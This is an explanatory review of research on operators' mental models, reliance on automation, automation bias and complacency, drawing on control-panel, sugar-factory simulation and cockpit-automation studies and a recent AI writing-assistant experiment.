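# When understanding a system better goes with more errors: evidence from studies of mental models and reliance on automation

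## The claim, and what is meant by understanding, reliance and error

People who work with a machine form a picture of what it does, what it will do next and how it will respond to their actions. Psychologists call this picture a mental model. Some studies find that people with better mental models make more mistakes, although those who train operators or design software usually expect them to make fewer. The most direct case is *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), in which some people watched a video on how to use an AI writing assistant and others watched a longer video that also explained how the assistant works. Those who saw the longer video understood the assistant better, but their cover letters had more grammatical errors, not fewer as the researchers had predicted.

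### Why safety engineers would expect the opposite

The prediction had a respectable basis in control theory. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook of system safety, takes from that field the condition that any controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls. A thermostat's model can be as small as the current temperature, the target and perhaps a rule about how temperature changes, while controlling air traffic takes a very large model. Either model has to cover how the variables relate, what state the process is in now, and how that state can change. When the model doesn't match the process, the controller issues unsafe commands, issues the right command at the wrong time, or fails to act. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* mistakenly thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. The pilots of the Boeing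 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 mistakenly thought that the letter R denoted the radio beacon near the city.

Policy writers have adopted the same view. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls user understanding "critical to safe operation" and recommends qualification standards for it.

In Leveson's two examples, though, the captain was wrong about whether some doors were shut, and the pilots were wrong about what a symbol stood for. A lecture on the machinery of ferry doors would probably not have helped the captain, who needed an indicator on the bridge or a crew member to tell him whether they were shut. So the principle that a controller needs an accurate model is much better supported than the idea that explaining a machine's insides makes its operator safer. People confuse the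 two because the word "understanding" covers both.

### Four things called understanding

Rismani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mental model, following earlier research on music recommendation. A functional mental model is knowledge of how to use a system. A structural mental model adds knowledge of how the system works inside. For their writing assistant, a functional model includes knowing that the Tab key brings up suggestions. A structural model also includes knowing that a large language model (a program trained to continue text) produces a list of candidate sentences, which the platform filters before showing any.

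That division is useful for lessons but less useful for what people know, because it has no obvious place for how well the system performs. An older scheme by Lee and Moray, which *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* summarises, does include performance. It separates performance (what the automation can do), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Research on AI systems needs an even finer division, since at least four different things are called understanding.

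A structural lesson teaches knowledge of the mechanism, which a quiz can test. For instance, Rismani and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant trims its list of suggestions before the user sees them.

Simulation accuracy is researchers' term for how well a person can predict what a model will output for a given input. They test it by showing people an input and asking them to guess the output. Knowing how the model works does not guarantee accurate guesses. A person may know that a language model picks likely continuations and still have no idea which sentence it will produce next, while a regular user who has never heard of language models may guess quite well.

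Another kind of understanding is knowing the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Being able to predict what the system will do is not enough for this either. A doctor might foresee exactly which dose a prescribing program will recommend and not realise that the dose is wrong. A driver can know part of the boundary without any theory of the system, by having noticed that the lane camera works poorly in low sun. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, cites earlier researchers' proposal that drivers who know more about automation's limits will better judge when to trust it. Gaining such knowledge can be risky. Leveson observes that operators learn where the limits of safe behaviour currently lie by occasionally crossing them.

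Finally, people have a feeling of understanding, a sense that they know how the system works. Questionnaires easily pick up this feeling, which is one reason to interpret their results carefully. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned while working with AI support. That finding concerns skill at a task, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people judge their understanding of a system. Kahn and colleagues report a more relevant finding from behavioural research, that slight familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident in what it can do.

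A lesson can raise any one of these without changing the others. The longer 2026 video added material on how the assistant generates suggestions and how the user's text and instructions change them. None of the topics the researchers list for this material concerns the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes.

### Following and overriding

Reliance means acting on a system's output or recommendation, so an observer can count it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is an action, whatever the person feels at the time. Each time a system gives advice, the advice is either right or wrong and the user either follows or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes.

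| | User follows | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

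*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how often people should accept a system's suggestions, so they look at whether each suggestion was correct. An example from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, shows that people can follow a system equally often and score very differently. Suppose a system is right on seven of ten decisions, each with two options, and a user follows it seven times. If she follows all seven correct suggestions and overrides the three wrong ones, she scores 100%. If her seven include one, two or three of the wrong suggestions, her score falls to 80%, 60% or 40%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a formal measure that separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad.

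"Over-reliance" is used in more than one sense, which can mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues use it for an overall tendency to follow advice more often than the system is right. By that standard, the user who scored 40% does not over-rely, since she follows 70% of the advice of a system that is 70% accurate. By the table above, she over-relied three times and under-relied three times. The table's usage is better for a question about errors.

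*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies a stricter test. It records the user's own decision before showing the advice, and counts over-reliance only when the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user switched. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it cannot measure reliance when the user and system agreed from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have given one tend to stick to it.

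Language model outputs are hard to classify in the table for a different reason. They can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, or right only as a matter of opinion. A suggested sentence in a cover letter may have exactly the content the writer wants but a verb that disagrees with its subject. The writer may accept the sentence and correct the verb, as some people in the 2026 experiment said they did. Accepting flawed suggestions and submitting a flawed letter are therefore separate outcomes that studies need to measure separately.

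### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Trust is an attitude, and overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in automation in real-world use, gives an example from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators who had more confidence in themselves than in the automation tended to run the plant by hand. When there were too many faults for them to handle, they switched to the automation even though it was unreliable.

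The relationship between understanding and trust is less settled. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, users often lack a full understanding of complex automation, and trust can help to bridge the gap. On that account alone, a person who understood more would need to trust less. Rismani and colleagues suggest instead that explaining how the assistant worked may have signalled that it was competent, and so made people more willing to accept what it offered. They present this as one possible interpretation of their data and do not claim to have shown it.

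Automation bias means giving an automated cue more weight than other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to both commission and omission errors. A commission error is doing something wrong because the automation advised it, as when a doctor cancels a sound prescription in response to a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. Commission errors belong in the over-reliance cell of the table. Omission errors do too, if the absence of an alert counts as advice that all is well.

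Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. The third part implies that a driver who never looks at the road becomes complacent only at the moment of the crash, and it makes "complacency causes failures" true by definition. Without it, researchers can observe complacency before anything goes wrong. Kahn and colleagues give the example of an email that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

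Complacency and automation bias often occur together. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats them as related causes of the misuse of automation, both centred on a lapse of attention. But one can occur without the other, because complacency concerns how often someone looks, while automation bias concerns how they weigh what they see. For example, a pilot can show automation bias without complacency by checking every instrument and still siding with the computer when all the others contradict it.

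### Counting errors

People who follow more wrong advice do not necessarily make more errors overall. A short formula shows why, and also shows what researchers have to measure before they can draw conclusions about errors.

Let a be the system's accuracy, the share of its advice that is right. Let c be the chance that the user follows right advice, and w the chance that the user follows wrong advice. Let h be the user's own accuracy after overriding, that is, the chance of reaching the right answer alone. When the advice is right, following it produces no error, so the only errors come from overriding it (chance 1−c) and then getting the answer wrong (chance 1−h). When the advice is wrong, following it always produces an error, and overriding it produces one with chance 1−h. The expected share of decisions that end in error is therefore

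E = a(1−c)(1−h) + (1−a)[w + (1−w)(1−h)]

Suppose a user with h = 0.6 faces 100 decisions, and something such as a reassuring lesson makes the user more trusting. The chance of following right advice rises from 0.70 to 0.90, and the chance of following wrong advice from 0.40 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Source of error, per 100 decisions | a = 0.8, before | a = 0.8, after | a = 0.6, before | a = 0.6, after |
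|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode right advice, then erred | 9.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Followed wrong advice | 8.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Overrode wrong advice, then erred anyway | 4.8 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Total errors | 22.4 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 35.2 |

Over-reliance rises by three quarters in both cases. Total errors fall with the better system and rise with the worse one.

A user working alone gets the answer right with probability h, here 0.6. Following right advice one more time therefore prevents 1−h errors on average, here 0.4, and following wrong advice one more time adds h errors. With the 80% accurate system, the more trusting user follows 16 more pieces of right advice and 6 more pieces of wrong advice, which prevents 6.4 errors and adds 3.6. With the 60% system, the user follows 12 more of each, which prevents 4.8 errors and adds 7.2. In this example, the extra trust reduces total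 errors only if the system is more than about 69% accurate.

Suppose instead that c and w rise by the same amount, so that the user follows more of both the correct and the wrong advice, with no change in discrimination. Errors then fall if a is greater than h, meaning the system is better than the person, and rise if a is smaller. Schoeffer and colleagues reach a matching result for two-option tasks in an earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, where following more advice "blindly" raises expected accuracy even though people have become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

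People who defer to an AI system in the right cases can be more accurate than people who always defer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) contains a formal model in which workers defer whenever their own chance of being right falls below some cutoff. As the cutoff rises, workers defer more, and the accuracy of their final answers first rises and then falls. It is highest when the cutoff equals the system's accuracy, because workers then defer exactly when the system is more likely to be right than they are.

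System accuracy also matters a great deal in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Whether such a tool reduces errors overall depends on how often it is wrong and how its users respond when it is.

The formula uses the same h whether the system is right or wrong, but h will often differ between the two. Cases that the system gets wrong may also be hard for the person, or they may be very easy, as a misspelt word is for a careful reader. When the system's mistakes are easy to spot, h is close to 1 on those cases, so nearly every wrong suggestion that a user follows adds an error the user would otherwise have avoided. In a task with only two options, h drops out of the formula because overriding right advice always produces an error and overriding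 wrong advice always avoids one. This leaves E = a(1−c) + (1−a)w.

Under the formula, the four kinds of understanding can affect E differently. A person who learns where the system fails should follow more right advice and less wrong advice, so E should fall whatever the system's accuracy. A person who only becomes more comfortable with the system may follow more of both, in which case the effect on E depends on a. Knowing the mechanism could change reliance in either of these ways, or in neither. In the 2026 writing assistant study, two of every five suggestions contained deliberate errors. This corresponds only roughly to a = 0.6, the less favorable column, because participants chose among five suggestions at a time and could avoid the bad ones.

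### Three readings of the claim

"Better understanding goes with more errors" can mean at least three things. Evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

On the causal reading, teaching people how a system works makes them err more. To test this, researchers have to assign people to the lesson at random, check that the lesson raised understanding, and count errors in the finished work. They can't just count the wrong suggestions people accept, because errors in the finished work can fall while that number rises. Even if the taught group made more errors, the experiment would show only that the lesson caused them, not that understanding did. A long lesson may tire people or make the system look impressive. To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers would want a comparison lesson of the same length and polish that leaves out how the system works.

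On the correlational reading, people who understand a system better also make more errors, whether or not teaching them caused the errors. Testing this requires only measuring understanding and errors in the same people. But heavy users tend to know a system better and also have more chances to make errors with it, and an organisation may give its hardest cases to its best-informed staff. Causation may even run the other way. If operators discover a system's limits by overstepping them, as Leveson describes, then errors produce understanding, and we should expect the two to be correlated in people who are learning well.

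The no-benefit reading, which is the most modest, is that understanding does not help and errors stay about the same. It is also the easiest to assert on too little evidence, because a small study can easily miss a substantial benefit. With 24 people in each group, as in the 2026 experiment, a standard two-sided test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research. Support for the no-benefit reading would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any worthwhile improvement. It would also need proof that people learned what the lesson taught, because otherwise the study would not have tested the effect of understanding.

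A trainer would act differently on each reading. If better understanding causes more errors, she should change the lesson or drop it. If understanding merely fails to help, the lesson wastes time but does no harm. A correlation alone gives her no reason to act yet.

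## Control tasks and simple devices: whether theory helped people run a system, 1980 to 1995

The process industries, which run plants such as refineries and chemical works, have traditionally taught operators some of the theory behind the process. Shepherd (1992) listed this as one of the four main kinds of training in these industries, along with on-the-job instruction, simulators and experience. The value of teaching theory seemed obvious. Morris (1983), in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, reviewed what psychologists and engineers had written on the subject and found a general opinion that people's ability to solve a problem depends on what they know about it.

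The phrase "mental model" did little to make this opinion more precise. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, warned that research on mental models might show only that people have to know something to do their jobs. Even under the narrower definition they proposed, every competent operator would have a mental model, so a trainer would still have to decide what to teach.

Everyday experience suggested that a manual writer might leave the theory out. In the early 1980s, almost anyone could dial an overseas call, though hardly anyone knew how a telephone exchange worked. Some large word processor makers had apparently decided to leave explanations of how the machines worked out of their manuals.

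### A starship's control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, gave both of these examples and then tested the question on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. They published the experiments in a journal the following year. The operator's goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for when the device worked normally and eight for when a hidden part had failed. With some of these failures, the light could not be made to flash, and the correct response was to report a fault and shut the panel down.

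Half the participants, chosen at random, formed the rote group and learned only the steps. The model group first studied a diagram and a few pages of text that presented the panel as the weapons control of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power ran from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and a selector switch determined which accumulator would discharge into the phasers, the ship's guns. Lights showed whether the booster and the main accumulator were working, but the secondary accumulator had no light. The model group therefore had a structural mental model of the panel, while the rote group had a functional one. The model group had to answer every question on a quiz correctly before going on, so they had certainly learned the lesson.

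The group given the explanation did better than the rote group on nearly every measure. They took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, against 270 for the rote group, and made about half as many mistakes while learning. In a test straight afterwards they carried out 82% of the procedures correctly, against 70%, and a week later 78%, against 71%. They were also better at spotting needless steps that Kieras and Bovair had put in some of the procedures. After a week they skipped these steps 48% of the time when it was possible, against 16%. But the explanation took about 19 minutes on average to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training on the ten procedures, so people would have got through the procedures sooner without it.

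The model group made fewer errors overall but more of one kind. The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying Kieras and Bovair's percentages by each group's total number of errors. Both groups did about the same number of test trials.

| First error on the trial | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Tried both accumulators when one was enough | 108 | 66 |
| Did not try the other accumulator when they should have | 60 | 21 |
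| Pressed a firing button with the selector on the wrong setting | 33 | 3 |
| Gave up without pressing the firing button | 15 | 49 |
| Everything else | 84 | 35 |
| All errors | 300 | 174 |

People who understood the panel were about three times as likely as people who had only memorised steps to conclude, mistakenly, that it could not work and so never press the button. They had probably made a diagnosis from the lights and trusted it too much. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model can impair some aspects of performance. They also noted that this pattern rules out the idea that the *Star Trek* story just made people try harder.

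The most common mistake in both groups was to try the other accumulator when the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. In that situation the phasers themselves had to be broken, so switching accumulators could not help. The diagram contained everything needed to work this out, but most of the model group evidently did not make the inference, since 80% of them tried the other accumulator, compared with 90% of the rote group.

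A second, much smaller experiment showed that the benefit came from the model helping people work out the procedures. Ten people, five in each group, had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The model group found the first procedure in 7.4 actions on average (the minimum was 7). Four of the five in the rote group began with a procedure that needed only 5 actions, and they took 26 on average. They worked through the switches from left to right or tried combinations, and some complained that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. On the first run through the malfunctions, the rote group needed 23.1 actions per problem and the model group needed 9.2. By its third run the rote group needed 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second, so practice had nearly made up for the missing explanation.

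Kieras and Bovair concluded that how-it-works knowledge helps when it lets the user infer the exact steps to take, and that it can be shallow and incomplete and still help. It should matter most when a device is new, has broken down or has to do something unusual, and little when the steps are obvious or the user already knows them well, as with the telephone. They added that people can misremember a model of a device, and that someone who has learned one wrongly may do worse than someone who never had one.

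But the *Star Trek* lesson mixed several things, including an entertaining story, some physics and a wiring plan. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with 30 people. Some learned how each control and light connected to the parts inside, with or without the story. Others learned only the story and its invented physics, such as how collapsing "energon rings" store power, and had to pass a test on it. The last group received no explanation. Each person then tried to work out what to do in ten situations.

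| Average number of actions tried | No story | With story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Information about the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by about 70%. Knowing the physics made no statistically reliable difference, but the two groups on the top row had only five people each, so the fall from 24.3 to 17.7 might still be a real but modest benefit. Kieras also wrote a computer program that could infer the procedures from only a list of the connections in the diagram and general rules about the flow of power, without any physics.

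People who learned about energon rings and people who learned about the wiring had both been taught how the panel worked, but only the second group could use what they had learned to work out which button to press.

### Principles in a simulated plant

Industrial plants are harder to control than a panel with two firing buttons because conditions keep changing while the operator thinks. *PLANT* (Morris, Rouse and Fath, 1985) describes a computer simulation of a production process in which people must keep the system running while they diagnose, repair and compensate for failures. Morris and Rouse (1985) used it in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* to study what an operator needs to know. They gave one group only minimal instructions. The other three groups received the same instructions plus procedures, principles (the dynamic relationships between parts of the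 process), or both.

A written test at the end confirmed that the instruction had changed what people knew. But the instruction had no effect on how much they produced, which was the main goal, or on how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures kept the plant more stable. Morris, whose dissertation describes the same experiment, concluded that principles had no apparent effect on performance and that trainers should be careful about including theory.

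A model did not help with the unfamiliar failures, although Kieras and Bovair expected it to help in exactly this case, where no procedure covers the failure. Their own condition suggests one explanation. On the panel, a person can trace the power from switch to light with a finger. Someone who knows how the parts of a changing process affect each other must still reason through several steps before acting, while the plant is running. Morris seems to have thought something similar, since she recommended helping operators use the knowledge they already have. Her fourth group produced no more than the others, even though it had learned how the principles related to the procedures.

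Morris and Rouse found no harm from teaching people principles, so their result favours the interpretation that understanding doesn't help. The written test shows that participants did learn the principles, as this interpretation requires, but we can't tell from it how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

Average performance can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes people make, as it would have on the starship panel. In *Analysis of User Procedural Compliance in Controlling a Simulated Process*, Mann and Hammer (1986) gave one group procedures for a simulated plant and another group similar procedures plus the plant's physical theory. How the two kinds of training affected procedural errors depended on the type of error. A trainer therefore needs to know which errors matter most in her plant, because a lesson that prevents many harmless slips but causes a few dangerous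 ones would do more harm than good.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, came closer to the idea that understanding and performance conflict. They had people control simple computer simulations and then answer written questions about them. The best known simulation is an imaginary sugar factory. The player tries to keep production at 9,000 tons by deciding on each turn how many workers to hire, and the computer then reports how much sugar the factory produced.

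Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, set out the rule behind the factory. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, it is

next output = 2 × workers − last output

Both quantities run from 1 to 12, and the computer sets any result outside that range to the nearest limit. On about two-thirds of turns, it also moves the output one step up or down at random. Players are not told the rule. Any output from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counts as on target.

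If the last output was 6,000 tons and a player hires 900 workers, the next output is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If she keeps 900 workers, the output after that is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons. Ignoring the random steps, production would keep alternating between these two levels for as long as she kept the same workforce. The same decision doubles production on one turn and halves it on the next because the effect of hiring depends on the previous output. People don't expect factories to behave like this, which makes the rule hard to discover and put into words.

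Controlling the factory is easier than describing it. If the same player hires 800 workers at the start, she gets 10,000 tons, which counts as on target. Hiring 900 next gives 8,000, and another 900 gives 10,000 again. By continuing to hire 900, she can stay on target, apart from the random steps, without knowing why. Hiring 900 is a sensible choice even for someone who has noticed only that 900 and the 9,000-ton target start with the same digit. In simulations by Buchner and colleagues, a player who always hired 900 was on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, and one who picked at random among 800, 900 and 1,000 was on target for 9.8. Students in their first experiment averaged about 7.6 in the first 30 turns and 9.1 in the next 30, so much of the apparent skill in this task requires no knowledge of the system.

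Someone who knew the rule would do far better. Rearranging the rule shows that the workforce should be halfway between the last output and the target. After an output of 7 (7,000 tons), a workforce of 8 gives exactly 9, and a random step either way still leaves the player on target. After an even number such as 6, the halfway point is 7.5, so the player must aim for an output of 8 or 10, and one random step in the wrong direction then misses the target. If steps up, steps down and no step are equally likely, this player is on target about five turns in six, or 25 out of 30. Full understanding, in a form that leads directly to an action, would therefore be very useful here, but the people in these experiments had a much more partial understanding.

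Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments, which examined practice, verbal instruction and thinking aloud while doing the task.

| What people had | Control of the system | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Better | No change |
| Verbal instruction | No change | Better |
| Thinking aloud only | No change | No change |
| Verbal instruction and thinking aloud | Better | – |

Practice taught people to run the system without enabling them to answer questions about it. The second row is the most important test of whether teaching helps. Instruction enabled people to answer more questions but did not improve their control, which, like the result from the simulated plant, favours the no-benefit reading. The last row is more hopeful for trainers, because instruction did improve control when people also had to talk through what they were doing. This fits Morris's view that operators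 need help using what they know.

The experiments became famous for a different result, that people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Berry and Broadbent correlated control scores with question scores in ten conditions, and nine of the ten correlations were negative. They ranged from 0.21 to −0.80, with an average of −0.31. The average was reliably below zero, but only one of the ten correlations was reliably negative on its own.

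Broadbent and a colleague, Hayes, later proposed that people learn in two ways. One, which researchers came to call explicit learning, is selective, effortful and easy to report. The other, implicit learning, passively picks up which events go together. If the two compete, a person who learns to control the factory implicitly will learn less that she can report, and a person who studies it explicitly will control it less well. Dienes and Berry (1997) offer some support for the idea in *Implicit learning*, a review of research on learning without awareness. They report that people who approach complex tasks rather passively often do at least as well as people who try to work out the underlying structure, but they conclude that convincing evidence on whether implicit knowledge is truly inaccessible was "not yet in".

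### What the good controllers had not seen

Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry, offered a simpler explanation for the negative correlation. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations. They call each combination, together with the output it leads to, a transition. A good controller reaches the target early and stays near it, and so keeps seeing the same few transitions, while a poor controller sees many different ones. The questionnaire asks about transitions from the whole set, such as what happens if the last output was 6,000 tons and the player now hires 900 workers, so the poor controller is more likely to have seen the answer.

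The explanation is that people who control the factory poorly see more of its behaviour and remember some of it. This doesn't require any conflict between two kinds of learning, and it doesn't imply that knowing more about the factory makes anyone control it worse.

In their first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn controlled the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who spent more turns on target saw fewer different transitions, and those who saw more answered more questions correctly. Students answered 56% of questions correctly when they had seen the transition being asked about and 39% when they had not. The first block showed no such link between turns on target and the number of different transitions, presumably because nearly everyone still had little idea how to control the factory.

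The second experiment had 81 students and three blocks of 20 turns. One group kept the same target, while the other had a new target in every block. A changing target should force people to explore more of the table, and if exposure produces knowledge, they should answer more questions. The table of correlations covers both experiments, and an asterisk marks each correlation that differs reliably from zero.

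| Correlation between | Experiment 1, second block | Experiment 2, same target | Experiment 2, changing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions seen and turns on target | −0.40* | −0.47* | −0.20 |
| Transitions seen and questions right | 0.37* | 0.33* | −0.22 |
| Turns on target and questions right | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

The group with a single target repeated the earlier pattern. The group with changing targets saw more transitions than the single-target group, 39.5 on average against 31.1, but answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. Buchner and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that these students saw too many different transitions, each too few times, to remember them. The students had picked up a crude but correct rule, that hiring as many workers as possible always gives the most sugar and hiring as few as possible always gives the least, and they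 used it to answer questions about transitions they had never seen.

The explanation applies only to people who are partway through learning. Someone who has learned nothing will do badly on both control and the questionnaire, someone who has worked out the rule will do well on both, and a sample with enough of either will show a positive correlation. In the first experiment, a statistical analysis put ten students into a group with these extremes and left 28 in the middle, among whom control and questionnaire scores correlated at −0.73. That correlation proves little, because the sorting used the same two scores, and removing people who are high on both or low on both will produce a negative correlation in almost any data. The correlation between control and the number of transitions seen, −0.67 in the middle group, is better evidence because the sorting did not use the number of transitions.

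There are two further reasons for caution. First, the correlation between control and questions answered, which the experiments set out to explain, was not reliably negative in either full sample. Second, if exposure were the only link between the two scores, their correlation should be roughly the product of the other two correlations in the table. That product is about −0.15 in the first experiment and −0.16 in the group with one target, fairly close to the −0.10 and −0.21 that Buchner and colleagues observed, but only about half of Berry and Broadbent's average of −0.31. Exposure may have had a stronger influence in the original study, or something else may have contributed.

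One possible explanation is a mismatch between the questionnaire and the task. A player who always hires about 900 workers can perform respectably while knowing nothing that the questionnaire covers. Buchner and colleagues argue that researchers should make sure the same information is relevant to what people can do and what they can say before contrasting the two. Dienes and Berry describe a similar requirement from other critics that a test should measure exactly the knowledge responsible for the performance. A player may need only the right rule of thumb. In an experiment by Stanley and others that Buchner and colleagues cite, giving people a rule of thumb for what to do next improved their control of a system built like the sugar factory.

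The exposure argument applies only to the correlation. It doesn't affect Berry and Broadbent's finding that instruction improved people's answers without improving their control, because they got that result by varying what people were taught, not by comparing people who happened to differ.

### Mistakes as a source of knowledge

The sugar factory task illustrates how errors can produce understanding, a possibility raised earlier by Leveson's remark about operators and the limits of safe behaviour. It also suggests what to check when a later study reports that people who know a system better make more mistakes with it. The researchers should have recorded what each person saw the system do, or at least how much and in how many different ways each person used it. They should be able to explain why their test questions matter for the task. It also helps to know how experienced the participants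 were, since the correlation may change sign between beginners, learners and experts.

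## Trained operators, trust and automation bias, 1990 to 2010

Students who run an imaginary sugar factory are beginners, and their mistakes have no real consequences. Airline pilots train for weeks on each type of aircraft, return to the simulator for regular checks, and have every reason to understand how it works. From the 1980s, more and more airliners had a flight management system, a set of computers that navigates a programmed route and can control speed and altitude for most of the flight.

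### What pilots did not know about the automation

In 1989 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, reported a survey of Boeing 757 pilots. The automation still surprised about 55% of them after more than a year on the aircraft. Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1992), in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, found much the same among Boeing 737 pilots.

Many of the surprises came from modes. An automated cockpit can climb, descend or hold speed in several ways, and the same input can mean different things in each. On the Airbus A320, the number 33 on the descent selector could mean an angle of 3.3 degrees or a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At approach speed, the first is a normal descent of roughly 800 feet a minute, and the second is about four times as steep. Investigators thought a mix-up between the two was a likely cause of the 1992 crash near Strasbourg, which killed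 87 people. A pilot therefore has to know both what each mode does and which one is active, and the system can change modes without a command from the pilot.

Sarter and Woods (1994) tested both kinds of knowledge in a follow-up to their survey. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated 737 through a scenario built around situations that had caused trouble before. In one of these situations, the pilot had to abandon a takeoff at low speed. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, was still active and would push the throttles forward again if the pilot pulled them back without disconnecting it. Many pilots did not disconnect it.

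The pilots could operate the system in standard situations but had difficulty in unusual ones. Sarter and Woods traced this difficulty to several causes. Some pilots were wrong about what a mode would do. Others could state a fact correctly when asked but did not use it when the flight required it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Many also did not realise that their understanding of the system had gaps, so they had no reason to look anything up.

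This is the best evidence from the period that poor understanding causes errors. Sarter and Woods did not teach some pilots more than others, so it isn't a controlled comparison, and they chose situations likely to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. But the link between belief and action is unusually direct. A pilot who thinks the throttles will stay where he puts them has no reason to disconnect the autothrottle, so his mistake can be explained without other factors such as heavier use or harder cases.

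Sarter and Woods also observed that pilots learned a small set of recipes for routine flying and had to discover the rest in service. This gave them a functional mental model, which was inadequate in situations the recipes didn't cover. The knowledge they lacked was more like the starship panel's wiring than its invented physics. So the cockpit studies do support teaching people how a system works, provided the teaching covers what the system will do next in a given state.

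### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

A pilot with a perfect model of the automation can still accept a bad recommendation from it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied this problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students and a simplified flight task. The students tracked a target while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Some also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was usually, but not always, right.

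When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without a computer responded to 97% of the same events. Missing an event because the computer didn't announce it is an omission error. Students also made commission errors, following the computer's recommendation about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted it. These rates cover only the moments when the experimenters had arranged for the computer to be wrong, so we can't infer from them how a mostly reliable computer would affect errors over a long flight.

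Professional pilots did no better in a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. Twenty-five pilots with experience of automated aircraft flew a simulator in which automated functions sometimes failed silently. They missed about 55% of the failures. Every pilot who received an engine fire message shut the engine down, even though the other indicators of a fire stayed normal.

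On a questionnaire, the pilots had said that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. They had the relevant knowledge but did not use it, much like the pilots Sarter and Woods studied. About two-thirds of them also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, when there had been none. An airline that interviewed these pilots after a real incident would probably have concluded that they had checked for other signs.

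An obvious remedy is to tell people about the bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tried this with students working alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. Working in pairs reduced neither. The different effects of training make sense if people need a prompt to use what they have learned. Bad advice on a screen can remind a trained student to check the gauges, but she gets no such reminder when the automation misses an event.

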